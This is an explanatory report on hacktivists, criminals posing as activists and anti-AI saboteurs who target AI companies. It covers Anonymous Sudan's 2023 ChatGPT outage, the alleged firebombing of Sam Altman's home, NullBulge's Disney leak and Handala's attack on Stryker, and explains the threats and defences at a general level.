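# Ideologically Motivated Attackers, Hacktivists and Anti-AI Saboteurs

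## Attackers who act from belief, and what they can attack

An ideologically motivated attacker is someone who attacks mainly to advance a belief, rather than for profit or on a state's orders. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have drawn such attacks, or similar ones, both online and in person. On November 8, 2023, a flood of traffic knocked the chatbot ChatGPT offline, and a group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility, as Paganini reported in *DDoS attack leads to significant disruption in ChatGPT services* (2023). The FBI agent Villalobos alleged in the *Criminal Complaint* (2026) that on April 10, 2026, a man from Texas threw a lit firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, who runs ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. The accused man has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder.

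The two episodes required quite different skills, and only one put lives at risk. But both came with a written statement of reasons, and neither statement was a demand for money.

### Belief, profit and orders

Security agencies usually sort attackers by motive. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Introduction to the Cyber Threat Environment* (2022) says that states act for geopolitical reasons, cybercriminals for money, terrorist groups out of violent ideology, thrill-seekers for satisfaction and insiders out of discontent. It puts hacktivists, who break into or disrupt computer systems to make a political or moral point, in a separate category. "Ideologically motivated attacker" is a wider term than "hacktivist" because it also covers a person who sets fire to a building or an employee who leaks a file out of conviction.

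Unlike attackers who act from belief, criminals attack to get money, and spies attack to get information for a state or another employer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* reports that a grand jury indicted a Google engineer for allegedly taking AI trade secrets while he secretly worked for two companies based in China. Prosecutors could bring that charge without knowing his opinion of AI.

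An attacker and a lawful protester may believe exactly the same thing, but they differ in what they do. Someone who expects AI to end humanity and marches with a placard is not an attacker, and neither is someone who sues an AI company or speaks against a data centre at a planning meeting.

Ideologically motivated attacks are common. ENISA (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, classed 57.3% of the incidents it recorded in 2025 as driven by ideology, 29.3% as driven by money and 5.9% as espionage by state-linked groups. These percentages do not measure severity. Many of the ideological incidents were distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a service with traffic so that real users cannot reach it. ENISA judged that financially motivated incidents, especially ransomware, had the greatest short-term impact. The figures also cover organisations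 of every sort across the EU, from ministries to transport firms, so they are weak evidence of how often ideologically motivated attackers target AI companies.

They also depend on someone having judged the motive correctly, which is hard. Some groups have two motives. FunkSec, which appeared in late 2024, mixed political messages with ransomware, and Security Affairs' *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report* (2025) quotes ENISA describing hacktivists more generally as taking up ransomware for funding and visibility. Other groups may be fronts, activist identities that criminals or a state use to hide who is acting and why. ENISA calls the state version "faketivism", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA*. Axios' *Anonymous Sudan hacking group sets sights on ChatGPT* (2023) mentioned experts who thought Anonymous Sudan might be a front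 for Killnet, a pro-Russian group. The tools don't help distinguish these groups, since criminals, hacktivists and states increasingly use the same ones.

With a single person, the difficulty is different. In the Altman case, prosecutors point to the defendant's writings against AI companies, while his lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, as reported in ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Both could be true, and a court has yet to weigh either. Sometimes the motive is simply unknown. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* describes a former employee who, prosecutors allege, hid a recorder in an executive meeting room to capture confidential talk about the company's technology. A rival firm, a foreign state or a campaigner could all want such a recording. The word "mainly" in the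 definition therefore matters a good deal, and for many incidents the motive can only be recorded as an unconfirmed claim.

### Three aims

Some attackers want to punish a company for its politics or its conduct. On the day of the 2023 outage, Anonymous Sudan posted a list of reasons on Telegram. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is down again*, the post accused OpenAI of cooperating with Israel and criticised Altman's willingness to invest more there. A bank with the same ties could have drawn the same accusation. According to Axios, by December the group was also claiming to have targeted the video game Rocket League, so its claimed targets were not limited to AI companies.

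Others want AI to be open to all, and object that a few companies control the most capable models and decide who may use them and on what terms. An attacker with this belief would take a model and publish it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A leak alone does not show the leaker's motive, though, since people also leak things for status or for fun.

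The remaining aim is to stop AI or at least slow it down. Attackers may object to job losses or data centres' electricity use, or fear that AI will kill everyone. According to Villalobos, the document that police took from the suspect in the Altman case included a part about "our impending extinction". Extremism experts interviewed by Combs (2026) in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* partly blame the industry's own talk, because people who hear that AI is both inevitable and disruptive can start to feel desperate.

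Attackers with different aims need different targets. Someone who wants to punish a company needs a visible effect, and taking its public website offline for an afternoon is enough. Someone who wants AI to be open needs a copy of the model, which an outage doesn't provide. Someone who wants to slow AI down has to reach something scarce and slow to replace, such as the data centers, their power supply or the people with the knowledge.

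The aim of opening AI to everyone also conflicts directly with the aim of stopping it. Publishing a model makes it permanently available to anyone with enough computing power, and a later fire or blackout at the developer's premises can't reverse that. Someone who thinks advanced AI is lethal would see a leak as about the worst outcome possible, while someone who wants everyone to have AI would see a burnt data centre as a loss. The two may hate the same company and still have good reason to obstruct each other, so "anti-AI" is a poor label for the whole field. Either aim can be combined with a wish to punish a company, because leaks and fires both hurt it.

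### What there is to attack

Most people use AI models as online services. The model runs on computers the developer owns or rents, and users send it requests through a website or an app. Other companies' software connects through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another and get answers back. Users receive the model's answers but never the model itself. The developer can therefore watch for misuse and refuse service, but the service has to stay reachable from the open internet, which RAND notes limits how far a company can isolate its models. A denial-of-service attack exploits the same openness by flooding the service with traffic. It steals nothing, and the service works again once the flood ends or the company filters it out.

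A model consists largely of its weights, a very large set of numbers that hold what it has learned. During training, a program shows the model enormous amounts of text or images and adjusts these numbers a little at a time to improve its predictions. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and knows the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights and thinks a thief might work it out from them.

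Weights are so valuable because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cited training costs of about $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model handles. Someone who steals the weights pays only to run the model. The weights of the largest models fill terabytes of storage, which helps defenders because copying them out of a company takes time and leaves traces. Some developers deliberately publish their weights, and the result is called an open-weight model. Nobody needs to steal those weights, and, as RAND points out, guarding particular copies no longer has any value.

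A model's weights are derived from its training data. Developers collect much of this data with crawlers, programs that gather web pages automatically, and buy more from commercial suppliers. RAND therefore considers it less exclusively under a company's control than the weights. This allows data poisoning, which means altering or planting data so that a model trained on it learns something wrong. An attacker may not need to break into anything, because the developer's own crawler might collect the planted material. But the attacker cannot know whether a developer will use the material or notice and discard it, and any effect would appear only after the next round of training.

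Thieves may target an AI developer's staff to gain access to its models. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and planting a candidate in a job interview, and its interviewees broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk. An insider is someone with legitimate access that the general public lacks, usually an employee, contractor or tester, but also a business customer to whom the developer has entrusted a copy of a model. An attacker who wants AI to stop may target a researcher or executive personally, largely regardless of what that person can access. Security measures designed to stop thieves from exploiting staff access, such as limits on who can open which file, do not protect staff from these personal attacks.

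Everything else depends on buildings and power supply. Companies train and run models in data centres, large halls of specialised computers that need a lot of electricity and cooling. Their laboratories and head offices are separate and usually in cities. Owners cannot hide or move a data centre, and local officials typically consider plans for a new one in public, which draws them into the dispute too. Damage at one site can halt the work there, although a company with several sites can shift some of it elsewhere.

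RAND's study deals only with the theft of weights. It explicitly excludes service availability and training data poisoning, and it treats attacks on staff only as a way to get the weights. That scope was reasonable for a report mostly about spies, but it means the study covers the attacker who wants AI to be open and largely misses the other two.

### From lawful protest to violence

Opposition to AI takes forms that differ in law and in the harm they do:

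- **Lawful protest** breaks no law. Demonstrators against AI gathered in Frederick, Maryland, in a photograph that accompanies the article by Combs.
- **Civil disobedience** breaks a law openly and without violence, and the person accepts the penalty as part of the message. Wilkins (2026), in *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers*, described people across the United States who were risking their freedom to oppose data centres in their communities.
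- **Sabotage** is deliberate damage to property or systems in order to stop or hinder an activity. In September 2026 protesters ransacked an AI laboratory and left graffiti that called on others to burn data centres, as Wilkins reported in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (2026).
- **Violence** is directed at people, or shows no regard for whether they are hurt. The firebomb at Altman's home belongs here, if the allegations hold, even though it burned only the top of a gate and injured nobody.

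Real events can involve more than one step. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, described residents arrested at public meetings and local officials threatened in the same local disputes. A threat can be a crime in itself. An arrest at a meeting may end without a conviction, and the person arrested may have believed, correctly, that they were acting lawfully. In the Netherlands, police arrested hundreds of people after a protest against a Microsoft data centre and seized break-in tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*. The tools suggest that someone came prepared for more than a demonstration, but they are not evidence about the rest of the crowd.

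The steps classify acts and do not describe a progression that people follow. Finding out whether protest leads some people to sabotage, or gives them a reason to stop short of it, would require studying movements rather than a list of acts.

### Why motive matters to a defender

Attackers with a message usually want publicity, unlike a spy who copies a model's weights and hopes nobody ever finds out. Anonymous Sudan published its reasons within hours. The suspect in the Altman case allegedly put his name on his document and emailed a version to people at his former college on the day of the attack. An attack that fails technically can still succeed for such people because it draws attention anyway, and what the company says afterwards becomes part of the result. The wish for attention also gives defenders some warning. Infosecurity Magazine reported that attacks claimed by the Russian group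 NoName057(16) rose around national elections and public shows of EU support for causes that Russia opposes. An AI company can likewise guess which announcements will make it a target.

Prison is also less of a deterrent to attackers who act from belief. The suspect in the Altman case allegedly wrote "I must lead by example" about urging others to commit crimes. This affects how to read expert estimates of risk, because when RAND asked specialists how feasible each method of theft was, they were meant to consider whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead given the costs and the risk. A person who expects to be caught and does not mind will attempt things that a more careful attacker of equal skill would not. It is unclear how many such people there are. Hacktivists mostly hide behind pseudonyms, and even the Altman suspect fled from the house, by the FBI's account, before he went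 on to OpenAI's headquarters.

Companies can pay a ransom to attackers who want money, though they may be wise not to, and much of ordinary security works by making an attack cost more than it would bring in. RAND gives the example of an estimate that a certain means of breaking into the Chrome browser would cost $500,000 to buy or develop, and warns that such figures are misleading when the attacker is a state that already owns the tools. They are also misleading when the attacker acts from belief, because there is no expected income to compare with the cost. A group like FunkSec, which also wants money, is an exception.

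Attackers who act from belief are still limited by their skills and resources. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security rates hacktivists as generally less sophisticated than states or organised criminals, and says they often rely on widely available tools that take little skill. Good defences can therefore stop many people whom no penalty would deter. A company could, in principle, end a dispute over a contract or an investment by giving it up, though this would show other attackers that the method works. It has no comparable concession to offer someone who wants it to stop building AI.

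## Attacks that knock AI services offline

Hacktivists of every cause rely on denial-of-service attacks because these attacks don't require breaking into a system and their effects are public within minutes. The confirmed attacks on AI companies have caused short outages and no known lasting damage. However, chatbots are unusually expensive to defend, and identifying who caused an outage can be harder than restoring service.

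### How a flood works

Every online service is limited by how much data its internet connection can carry and how many requests its computers can process in a second. A denial-of-service attack exceeds one of these limits with traffic from so many machines that blocking any one of them achieves little. Many attackers use a botnet, a collection of hacked home devices. According to Cloudflare's *Inside LameDuck* (2024), Anonymous Sudan instead rented servers, which can send more traffic than home devices, and relayed the traffic through other people's machines to hide its origin. Cloudflare has first-hand data because it was one of the group's targets, but it also has a commercial interest because it sells protection against such attacks.

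A network flood sends enough traffic to fill the target's connection, and the content of that traffic hardly matters. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the largest attacks by Rapper Bot, a botnet for hire, exceeded six terabits (six trillion bits) per second, and the botnet was reportedly behind the outages at the social network X on March 10, 2025.

An application flood sends requests that look like those of real users, and each one makes the service's computers do some work. It needs far less traffic than a network flood and is harder to filter, because a network flood stands out by its size, while here the defender has to tell false requests from real ones.

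Some requests take much more computing power to process than others. Cloudflare found that Anonymous Sudan sometimes targeted the demanding ones, which did more harm than flooding dozens of lighter ones. An ordinary website answers most requests by sending a stored copy of a page, which takes little computing power. A chatbot has to run its model on scarce, specialised chips for each new answer, so its main function also uses the most computing power.

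Suppose a chatbot can answer 1,000 requests a second, real users send 900 a second at peak times, and each answer costs the company $0.004 in computing. During a peak, an attacker spends $50 to send 600 false requests a second for an hour. The service now receives 1,500 requests a second and can answer only two thirds of them. If it cannot tell which are false, a third of its real users get no answer. The table compares this with the same flood against a stored web page, which costs a millionth of a dollar per copy to send, and against a chatbot whose filter stops 95% of the false requests before they reach the model.

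| Target | False requests answered in the hour | Cost to the owner | Real requests unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored web page | 2,160,000 | $2.16 | 0 |
| Chatbot without a filter | 1,440,000 | $5,760 | 1,080,000 |
| Chatbot with a filter | 108,000 | $432 | 0 |

Even with the filter, the company spends more than eight times what the attacker does. But its service stays up, and an attacker who wanted a visible outage has failed. The filter doesn't need to be perfect either. The chatbot has room for 100 extra requests a second, so stopping five sixths of the flood is enough. (A company that owns its computers would feel the cost mainly as lost capacity and not as a bill.)

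An attack can also cut users off from a chatbot by taking down its login page or website, even if the model behind it is idle. Nobody has published enough about the 2023 attack on ChatGPT to show which part failed.

### Anonymous Sudan and ChatGPT

ChatGPT went down for about 90 minutes on November 8, 2023, starting shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern Time, according to the news item *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first blamed the outage on high demand, since the company had announced new features that week. OpenAI later said the traffic pattern suggested a denial-of-service attack.

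The attackers evidently objected to the first explanation. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) quotes a post from the same day in which the group promised to force OpenAI to admit it was under attack, as it said it had forced Microsoft to do. Five months earlier, the group had accused Microsoft of lying about a "technical issue".

The CyberWire's *Anonymous Sudan claims attacks on ChatGPT and Cloudflare* (2023) reproduced the group's reasons in full. The group objected to OpenAI's dealings with Israel, the use of AI in weapons and by intelligence agencies such as Mossad, and what it considered ChatGPT's bias against Palestinians. It also wrote that OpenAI was American and that the group was targeting any American company. That last reason fits its behaviour best, since prosecutors allege that it attacked the retailer Target on November 4 and Cloudflare on November 9.

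The FBI agent Peterson wrote in *Complaint USA v. Ahmed Salah Yousif Omer* that the group also threatened persistent attacks unless OpenAI changed ChatGPT's behaviour and dismissed its head of research. The second demand seems to concern an OpenAI manager who had allegedly dehumanised Palestinians in social media posts. Peterson dates the threat to November, but the dispute over the posts probably took place in December, when the group attacked ChatGPT again.

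Many observers thought the group's professed identity was an act. The CyberWire described it as a Kremlin front posing as Islamists. The group cooperated with the pro-Russian Killnet, posted in Russian and rented servers that some researchers thought a grassroots group could not afford. Peterson's investigation pointed to people in Sudan instead. Investigators found no outside funding and no sign that officials in Russia, Sudan or anywhere else were involved, according to a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2024). Cloudflare has argued that charges against two Sudanese men do not exclude some Russian involvement. One small detail in the indictment counts against a close connection. In January 2023, one of the accused allegedly had to ask another Telegram user whether he ran the Anonymous Russia channel before asking him to share a post.

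In October 2024 a US court unsealed the indictment of two brothers, Ahmed Salah Yousif Omer and Alaa Salah Yusuuf Omer. Axios' *Feds unmask duo running one of the most prolific hacker gangs* (2024) called it the clearest picture yet of who ran the group. Prosecutors charged both brothers with conspiracy to damage protected computers. They also charged Ahmed with three counts of damaging protected computers, over attacks on Microsoft, the games company Riot Games and the Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles. Prosecutors listed the attack on OpenAI among the 145 acts supporting the conspiracy charge, but did not make it a separate count. The same list includes a January 2024 attack on the interface to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

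Authorities abroad had already arrested the brothers in March 2024. The U.S. attorney, Martin Estrada, would not name the country or say whether the United States would seek their extradition. Ahmed could face life in prison and Alaa up to five years, according to The Record's *Sudanese brothers charged for ‘Anonymous Sudan’ attacks targeting critical infrastructure, government agencies* (2024). No court had yet tested the allegations in the indictment. The FBI seized the group's tool in March 2024, and Estrada reported no further attacks from that network.

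The best-known figure in the case, more than 35,000 attacks in about a year, includes every attack launched with the tool. Peterson found that the tool had more than 100 users, including paying customers, so an unknown share of the attacks had nothing to do with Sudan, Israel or any other cause.

The group also tried to make money from its own attacks. It asked Microsoft for $1 million to stop, and it asked the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own for $30,000. Its demands on Scandinavian Airlines rose from $3,500 to $3 million, according to Cloudflare. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that the FBI saw the famous attacks as, in effect, advertisements for the group's attack-for-hire service. The timing in OpenAI's case fits that view, since prosecutors cite a post of November 11, three days after the outage, that offered access for $100 a day or $1,700 for 30 days.

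People who studied the group disagree about its motives. Estrada thought it was driven mainly by ideology, with money "sprinkled in". The security firm CrowdStrike concluded that the brothers mainly wanted notoriety, and Cloudflare thought many of the operations looked more like ordinary cybercrime. In the attack on ChatGPT, the known demands were political and the group isn't known to have asked OpenAI for money, so it is a reasonable, though not pure, example of an attack motivated by belief.

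### Attacks since then

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek restricted new registrations, citing large-scale malicious attacks on its services. It named neither an attacker nor a motive, so it is unclear whether the attacks were ideological.

The air strikes that the United States and Israel began on Iran on February 28, 2026, set off the next big burst of hacktivism. By March 2, the security firm Radware had counted 149 claims of denial-of-service attacks against 110 organisations in 16 countries, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. Twelve groups made the claims, and two, Keymous+ and DieNet, accounted for nearly 70% of the activity. Governments made up almost half of the organisations named, followed by finance at 11.9% and telecommunications at 6.7%. Of the 149 claimed attacks, 107 were in the Middle East. AI companies were not a prominent part of the list, if they were on it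 at all.

These are counts of claims, and the effects were small where anyone checked. The security firm Sophos saw a surge in activity "but not an escalation in risk". In SecurityWeek's *Iran Cyber Front* (2026), CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that much of the publicised activity appeared to rest on claims rather than evidence. Another firm, Hudson Rock, found that many of the data thefts hackers announced at the time were fake.

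By April the attacks had reached technology companies in San Francisco. The Star's *Pro-Iran group takes credit for cyberattacks on Chime, Pinterest*, a Bloomberg report, covered two attacks claimed by the same pro-Iranian group. The first hit the financial company Chime on April 1. Customers complained that they could not reach its services, but Chime said that the disruption to its website was brief and that it lost no funds or customer data. The second hit the social network Pinterest on April 7. Pinterest said it had dealt with the attack within minutes and that less than 2% of its traffic was affected. The report described both websites as "knocked offline", which overstates the disruption Pinterest described. Bloomberg could not substantiate the group's claims about other American companies. A more serious attack on the social network Bluesky, also claimed by a pro-Iran group, appears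 to have lasted about 24 hours, according to SecurityWeek.

None of these companies is primarily an AI developer, but a claim from the same period does involve one. ThreatCluster's *OpenAI Cyberattack* (2026), an aggregator post, relayed a summary in which Cyber Av3ngers, a group tied to Iran, claimed responsibility for disrupting OpenAI's services on May 22, 2026. The summary includes no confirmation from OpenAI, no duration and no measurement of the effect, so both the attack and the group's responsibility for it are best treated as unverified.

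### Claiming an outage

A hacktivist group can benefit from claiming responsibility for an outage whether or not it caused it. The claim takes a single Telegram post and can bring attention, followers and, for a group that sells attacks, customers. As proof, groups usually link to a website that tests whether another site is responding, but this test can't identify the cause of an outage.

Anonymous Sudan sought independent confirmation of its attacks. Prosecutors allege that in January 2024 a member emailed NetBlocks, a company that reports on internet connectivity, asking it to look into disruptions at a telecommunications provider in Chad. NetBlocks published a graphic showing that the provider had lost its connection. The member then wrote again, posing as a journalist, to say that Anonymous Sudan had caused the outage and to ask the company to report it. Prosecutors attribute that attack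 to the group. In March 2024, however, the group posted a screenshot of Facebook being down among its own attack claims, and Peterson heard through a third party that the outage had internal causes.

AI services fail often enough on their own that a group could claim credit for outages it didn't cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that on September 3, 2026, errors began in Anthropic's Claude at about 13:23 UTC, in Grok at 13:30, and in ChatGPT shortly before 15:00. Anthropic cited an "infrastructure issue" and deployed a fix. The companies identified no common cause, and the large cloud providers' public status pages showed no major incident at the time. The article mentions no attack and no claim of one. But if a group had announced that afternoon that it was attacking the American AI industry, it could have pointed to the three outages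 as evidence, and the companies would have struggled to refute it while their engineers were still looking for the fault.

An attack may explain only part of an outage. OpenAI and other services had intermittent trouble of unknown cause in the two days before November 8, 2023, and Claude had unexplained problems on November 8. Prosecutors date the attack on OpenAI to November 7 and 8, so it does not account for the trouble on November 6. Nothing ties the group to Claude's problems.

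The company's version is not always more accurate than the attackers'. In November 2023, OpenAI's chief executive first gave the wrong explanation, and the group's claim was closer to the truth. He may have made an honest mistake, because a flood of plausible fake requests looks much like a rush of real users in the first hour, particularly in the week of a product launch.

Records from the attacker's own machines are better evidence than either side's statements. Peterson searched the group's server and matched many of the attacks launched from its administrator account to attacks the group had claimed on Telegram. The records also correctly listed the test attacks he had launched while posing as a customer, which gave him a check on their accuracy. Few cases produce evidence this good. For most outages, a sensible minimum is a statement from the victim that it saw hostile traffic, and an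 attacker's claim without one should count for very little.

### Duration, damage and defences

The outages varied widely in length. ChatGPT was down for about 90 minutes, and Archive of Our Own was back the next day, using Cloudflare's protection. In Kenya, Anonymous Sudan claimed attacks that lasted more than a week and reportedly caused massive disruption to government services. Cloudflare says the group severely affected networks that lacked proper protection. Cloudflare sells such protection, so it has an interest in making this claim, but the brief disruptions at Chime and Pinterest are consistent with it.

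Prosecutors put the damage to the group's American victims at more than $10 million. That averages about $300 for each of the 35,000 attacks, though the total excludes victims in other countries. Microsoft and PayPal each told Peterson they had lost millions, so thousands of the other attacks can have cost American victims very little. OpenAI has not published a figure for its loss.

Outages can cause worse harm than financial loss. In February 2024 an attack on Cedars-Sinai shut the hospital's emergency department for about eight hours and sent patients elsewhere, according to The Record. Because of that attack, one of the counts against Ahmed Omer includes recklessly causing serious injury or death. A 90-minute chatbot outage in 2023 was mostly a nuisance, but the same outage would matter more where people now rely on an AI service for urgent work. An attacker who only wants to embarrass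 the developer can't know who those people are.

Cloudflare recommends fairly standard defences. A protection service with very high bandwidth absorbs network floods before they reach the target. A filter rejects requests that look hostile, and rate limits cap how many each address can send. Stored copies of pages save the main servers from repeating work. Staff also need to plan for the first hour of an attack, which includes learning what normal traffic looks like.

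Stored copies help a chatbot less than a newspaper, because most of the chatbot's answers are new. They can protect the pages around the model but not the model itself. An AI company therefore depends more on rejecting false requests early, for instance by limiting how much each account can use, and on having spare capacity at busy times. However, strict limits also block some real customers, such as office workers who share one internet address, and idle chips are expensive.

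Customers can protect themselves by arranging a second provider to switch to. On the morning of the 2023 attack, this would have worked well for anyone whose backup wasn't Claude. But on September 3, 2026, a business that used ChatGPT and kept Claude and Grok as backups could have found all three impaired at once.

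## Criminals and states that pose as activists

An activist identity is easy to invent, since it takes only a name, a logo and a statement of a cause. Anonymous Sudan seems to have had real political motives as well as commercial ones, but other groups have used a cause mainly as cover. NullBulge said it defended artists against AI, but it turned out to be one man in California. Handala says it fights for the Palestinians, but according to the US government it belongs to Iran's intelligence ministry.

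### NullBulge and the Disney leak

NullBulge appeared in the spring of 2024 and targeted people who use AI image generators. It called itself a group "protecting artists' rights and ensuring fair compensation for their work", according to SecurityWeek's *Man Admits Hacking Disney and Leaking Data Disguised as Hacktivist*. Many artists resent image generators because developers trained them on artists' work without asking or paying, and some use lawful tools that alter their own pictures to disrupt the training.

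NullBulge reached its victims through an add-on for ComfyUI, a popular program for making pictures with the open-weight image generator Stable Diffusion, as 404 Media's *Man Who Hacked Disney With Malicious AI Tool Pleads Guilty* explains. The add-on hid code that gave the attacker access to the computer of anyone who installed it. NullBulge said it had hijacked the account of an unrelated developer, AppleBotzz, and tampered with his work. The security firm SentinelOne doubted this, because the add-on's page had never held a harmless version. SentinelOne's *NullBulge* suggests that NullBulge probably controlled the AppleBotzz identity itself. The man behind NullBulge later pleaded guilty and admitted posting the malicious program, which fits that view.

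A Disney employee downloaded it to his personal computer in April or May 2024. That gave the attacker access to an online account where the employee kept his passwords, including those for work, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee's Computer*. The attacker used those passwords to enter Disney's Slack, which its staff used for internal messages. In May he copied about 1.1 terabytes of data from thousands of channels.

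In July he wrote to the employee by email and on Discord, posing as a member of a Russian hacktivist group. He threatened to publish Disney's data and the employee's personal information. The employee did not reply, and on July 12 the attacker published everything, including the employee's bank and medical records. Disney fired the employee for misconduct, and he filed a wrongful termination complaint. Disney also reportedly stopped using Slack, according to SecurityWeek.

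In May 2025 Ryan Mitchell Kramer, then 25, agreed to plead guilty to two felonies, each carrying up to five years in prison: accessing a computer and obtaining information, and threatening to damage a protected computer. He also admitted accessing the computers of at least two other people who had downloaded the program. According to Hoodline's *Santa Clarita Man Sentenced For Disney Slack Hack* (2026), a federal judge sentenced him on May 15, 2026; MyNewsLA reported the sentence as one year and three months.

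SentinelOne had concluded ten months before the plea that NullBulge was after money. The group sold login details from infected computers on a criminal forum. It also sold stolen OpenAI API keys, which let the buyer use OpenAI's models through someone else's account. Someone who wanted less AI would be unlikely to sell access to it. NullBulge also infected the computers of people who played BeamNG, a driving game with no obvious connection to AI art, and then installed ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

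A smaller contradiction concerns cryptocurrency. WatchGuard's *Ransomware*, the security company's catalogue of ransomware groups, notes that NullBulge professed to oppose cryptocurrency when it claimed to have breached a cryptocurrency company. Yet SentinelOne lists an address for receiving the cryptocurrency Monero among the group's traces. The two charges against Kramer did not cover the sales or the ransomware, so this part of the case depends on SentinelOne's investigation.

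### How one add-on can reach many AI users

People who run an open-weight model on their own computers usually need other software too, and volunteers supply much of it free. Anyone can publish on GitHub, where programmers share code, or on Hugging Face, where people share models and tools. Someone who installs an add-on from these sites is running a stranger's program, which can often access the same files and saved passwords as the user. Few users can read the code, and those who can would also have to check the ready-made components that many add-ons include. NullBulge hid its malicious code in such components.

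The attacker therefore does the work once, and each victim installs the result voluntarily. This takes little skill. SentinelOne rated NullBulge unsophisticated and found that it mostly used malware that other criminals also use. But the attacker has little control over who installs it. Kramer got into Disney because one of his victims happened to work there and kept work passwords where they could be accessed from a personal computer.

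The method also harms AI users and their employers far more than AI developers. The companies that make image generators, which an artists' group would most obviously oppose, suffered no evident harm. Users can protect themselves by keeping experimental software away from any computer or account that holds work passwords.

### Handala and the attack on Stryker

Handala is named after a cartoon character who symbolises the Palestinian cause. It has been active since December 2023, two months after the war between Israel and Hamas began, and SecurityWeek notes that it presents itself as a pro-Palestinian group. Iran's state broadcaster, PressTV, praised it as "heroic" in *Handala warns of expanded cyber campaign against US critical infrastructure* (2026).

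Check Point Research's *Handala Hack* (2026) traced three activist names to a single team affiliated with Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security. The team attacked Albania as Homeland Justice from 2022, and Israel as Karma and Handala. Its methods were very similar under all three names, and the destructive programs it used shared code. In some cases the team signed its messages to a victim as Karma and then published the stolen data as Handala. It sometimes connected to its victims directly from Iranian internet addresses.

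On March 11, 2026, eleven days after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, Handala attacked Stryker, a medical technology company in Michigan. The group used Stryker's own device management system to erase data from thousands of devices, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Handala claimed to have erased data from more than 200,000 systems, but The Cipher Brief put the number at nearly 80,000. Stryker sent home more than 5,000 workers in Ireland that day, according to news reports cited in Krebs on Security's *Iran-Backed Hackers Claim Wiper Attack on Medtech Firm Stryker* (2026).

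Stryker said in *Customer Updates* (2026) that the attack had not affected any of its products, but The Cipher Brief reported that emergency crews across Maryland lost access to a system that sends patients' heart readings to hospitals. Newmarker (2026) reported in *Stryker results miss after Q1 cyberattack, company sticks with guidance* that the disruption lasted into early April and that Stryker's first-quarter results fell short of forecasts. The company has since restored its manufacturing, ordering and shipping, and it kept its full-year forecast.

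Stryker is not an AI developer, but the attack did far more damage than any confirmed outage at an AI company. The method did not depend on what Stryker makes, so a state could use it against an AI company and claim the attack under an anti-AI name.

Eight days after the attack, the Justice Department seized four websites and said Iran's intelligence ministry had used them for "faketivist" psychological operations. The FBI had connected the sites through shared leak pages, Iranian internet addresses and similar methods. The security company Dataminr considers this stronger evidence than a security firm's opinion, because the government presented it to support a court-authorised seizure. Still, no defendant has contested it at trial, and the United States was at war with Iran at the time.

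Sources disagree about which part of the Iranian state is responsible. The Cipher Brief describes Handala as a front for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from the ministry. However, Israel National News' *Commander of Handala hacker group eliminated* (2026) reports that a Telegram channel affiliated with the Guards named Yahya Hosseini Panjaki as Handala's commander. Check Point had already identified him as a senior figure in the ministry, reportedly killed in an Israeli strike. Most of the evidence therefore points to the ministry.

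### What a state gains from an activist name

Check Point Research has argued that an activist name lets a state deny responsibility and makes an attack look like part of a popular cause. Denial can reduce the risk of retaliation, but Albania still broke off diplomatic relations with Iran after the 2022 attack. A Palestinian symbol may also win sympathy from people who would never support the Iranian government.

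The name also makes it easier to frighten people with little effort. *Influence Operations Disguised as Cyber Operations*, a study from the Israeli think tank JISS whose author used to work on Iran for the Israeli government, found that Handala mixes real break-ins with exaggeration. For example, Handala claimed to have exposed 50 Israeli pilots who had bombed Iran, but an Israeli researcher found that the data was old, came from a job-search website and was not necessarily about pilots. Losing websites hardly hurts such a group, and Handala was back at new addresses soon after the United States seized its old ones.

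JISS thinks Iran is gradually giving up deniability. In March 2026 the Iranian news agency Tasnim said that information from Handala had helped direct missile fire at the supposed location of an opposition news channel, which amounts to admitting Iran's connection to Handala. The Handala name is still useful to Iran because journalists and the public recognise it.

### Testing a claimed belief

Since anyone can write a manifesto, it is better to look at conduct, and particularly at conduct that would make sense for a believer but not for a criminal or a state agency. Six things are worth checking:

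- **Targets:** Does the group attack those its cause blames, and leave others alone?
- **Ransom demands:** Does it ask for money, or for a change in someone's behaviour?
- **Sales:** Does it sell stolen data, or attacks on request?
- **Timing:** Do its attacks follow events in the dispute it claims to care about, or a government's wars and quarrels?
- **Consistency:** Does it keep to the same cause for years?
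- **Court records:** What do seized computers, payments and guilty pleas show?

The Belarusian Cyber Partisans have no connection to the dispute over AI, but they are a useful comparison because they seem to believe in their cause. They formed in 2020, after President Alexander Lukashenko claimed victory in a disputed election. In January 2022, as Russian troops were arriving in Belarus before the invasion of Ukraine, the group announced that it had encrypted computers belonging to the state railway. Ransomware criminals use the same technique to get money, but the Partisans offered to hand over the keys if the government freed 50 political prisoners who needed medical care and kept Russian troops out.

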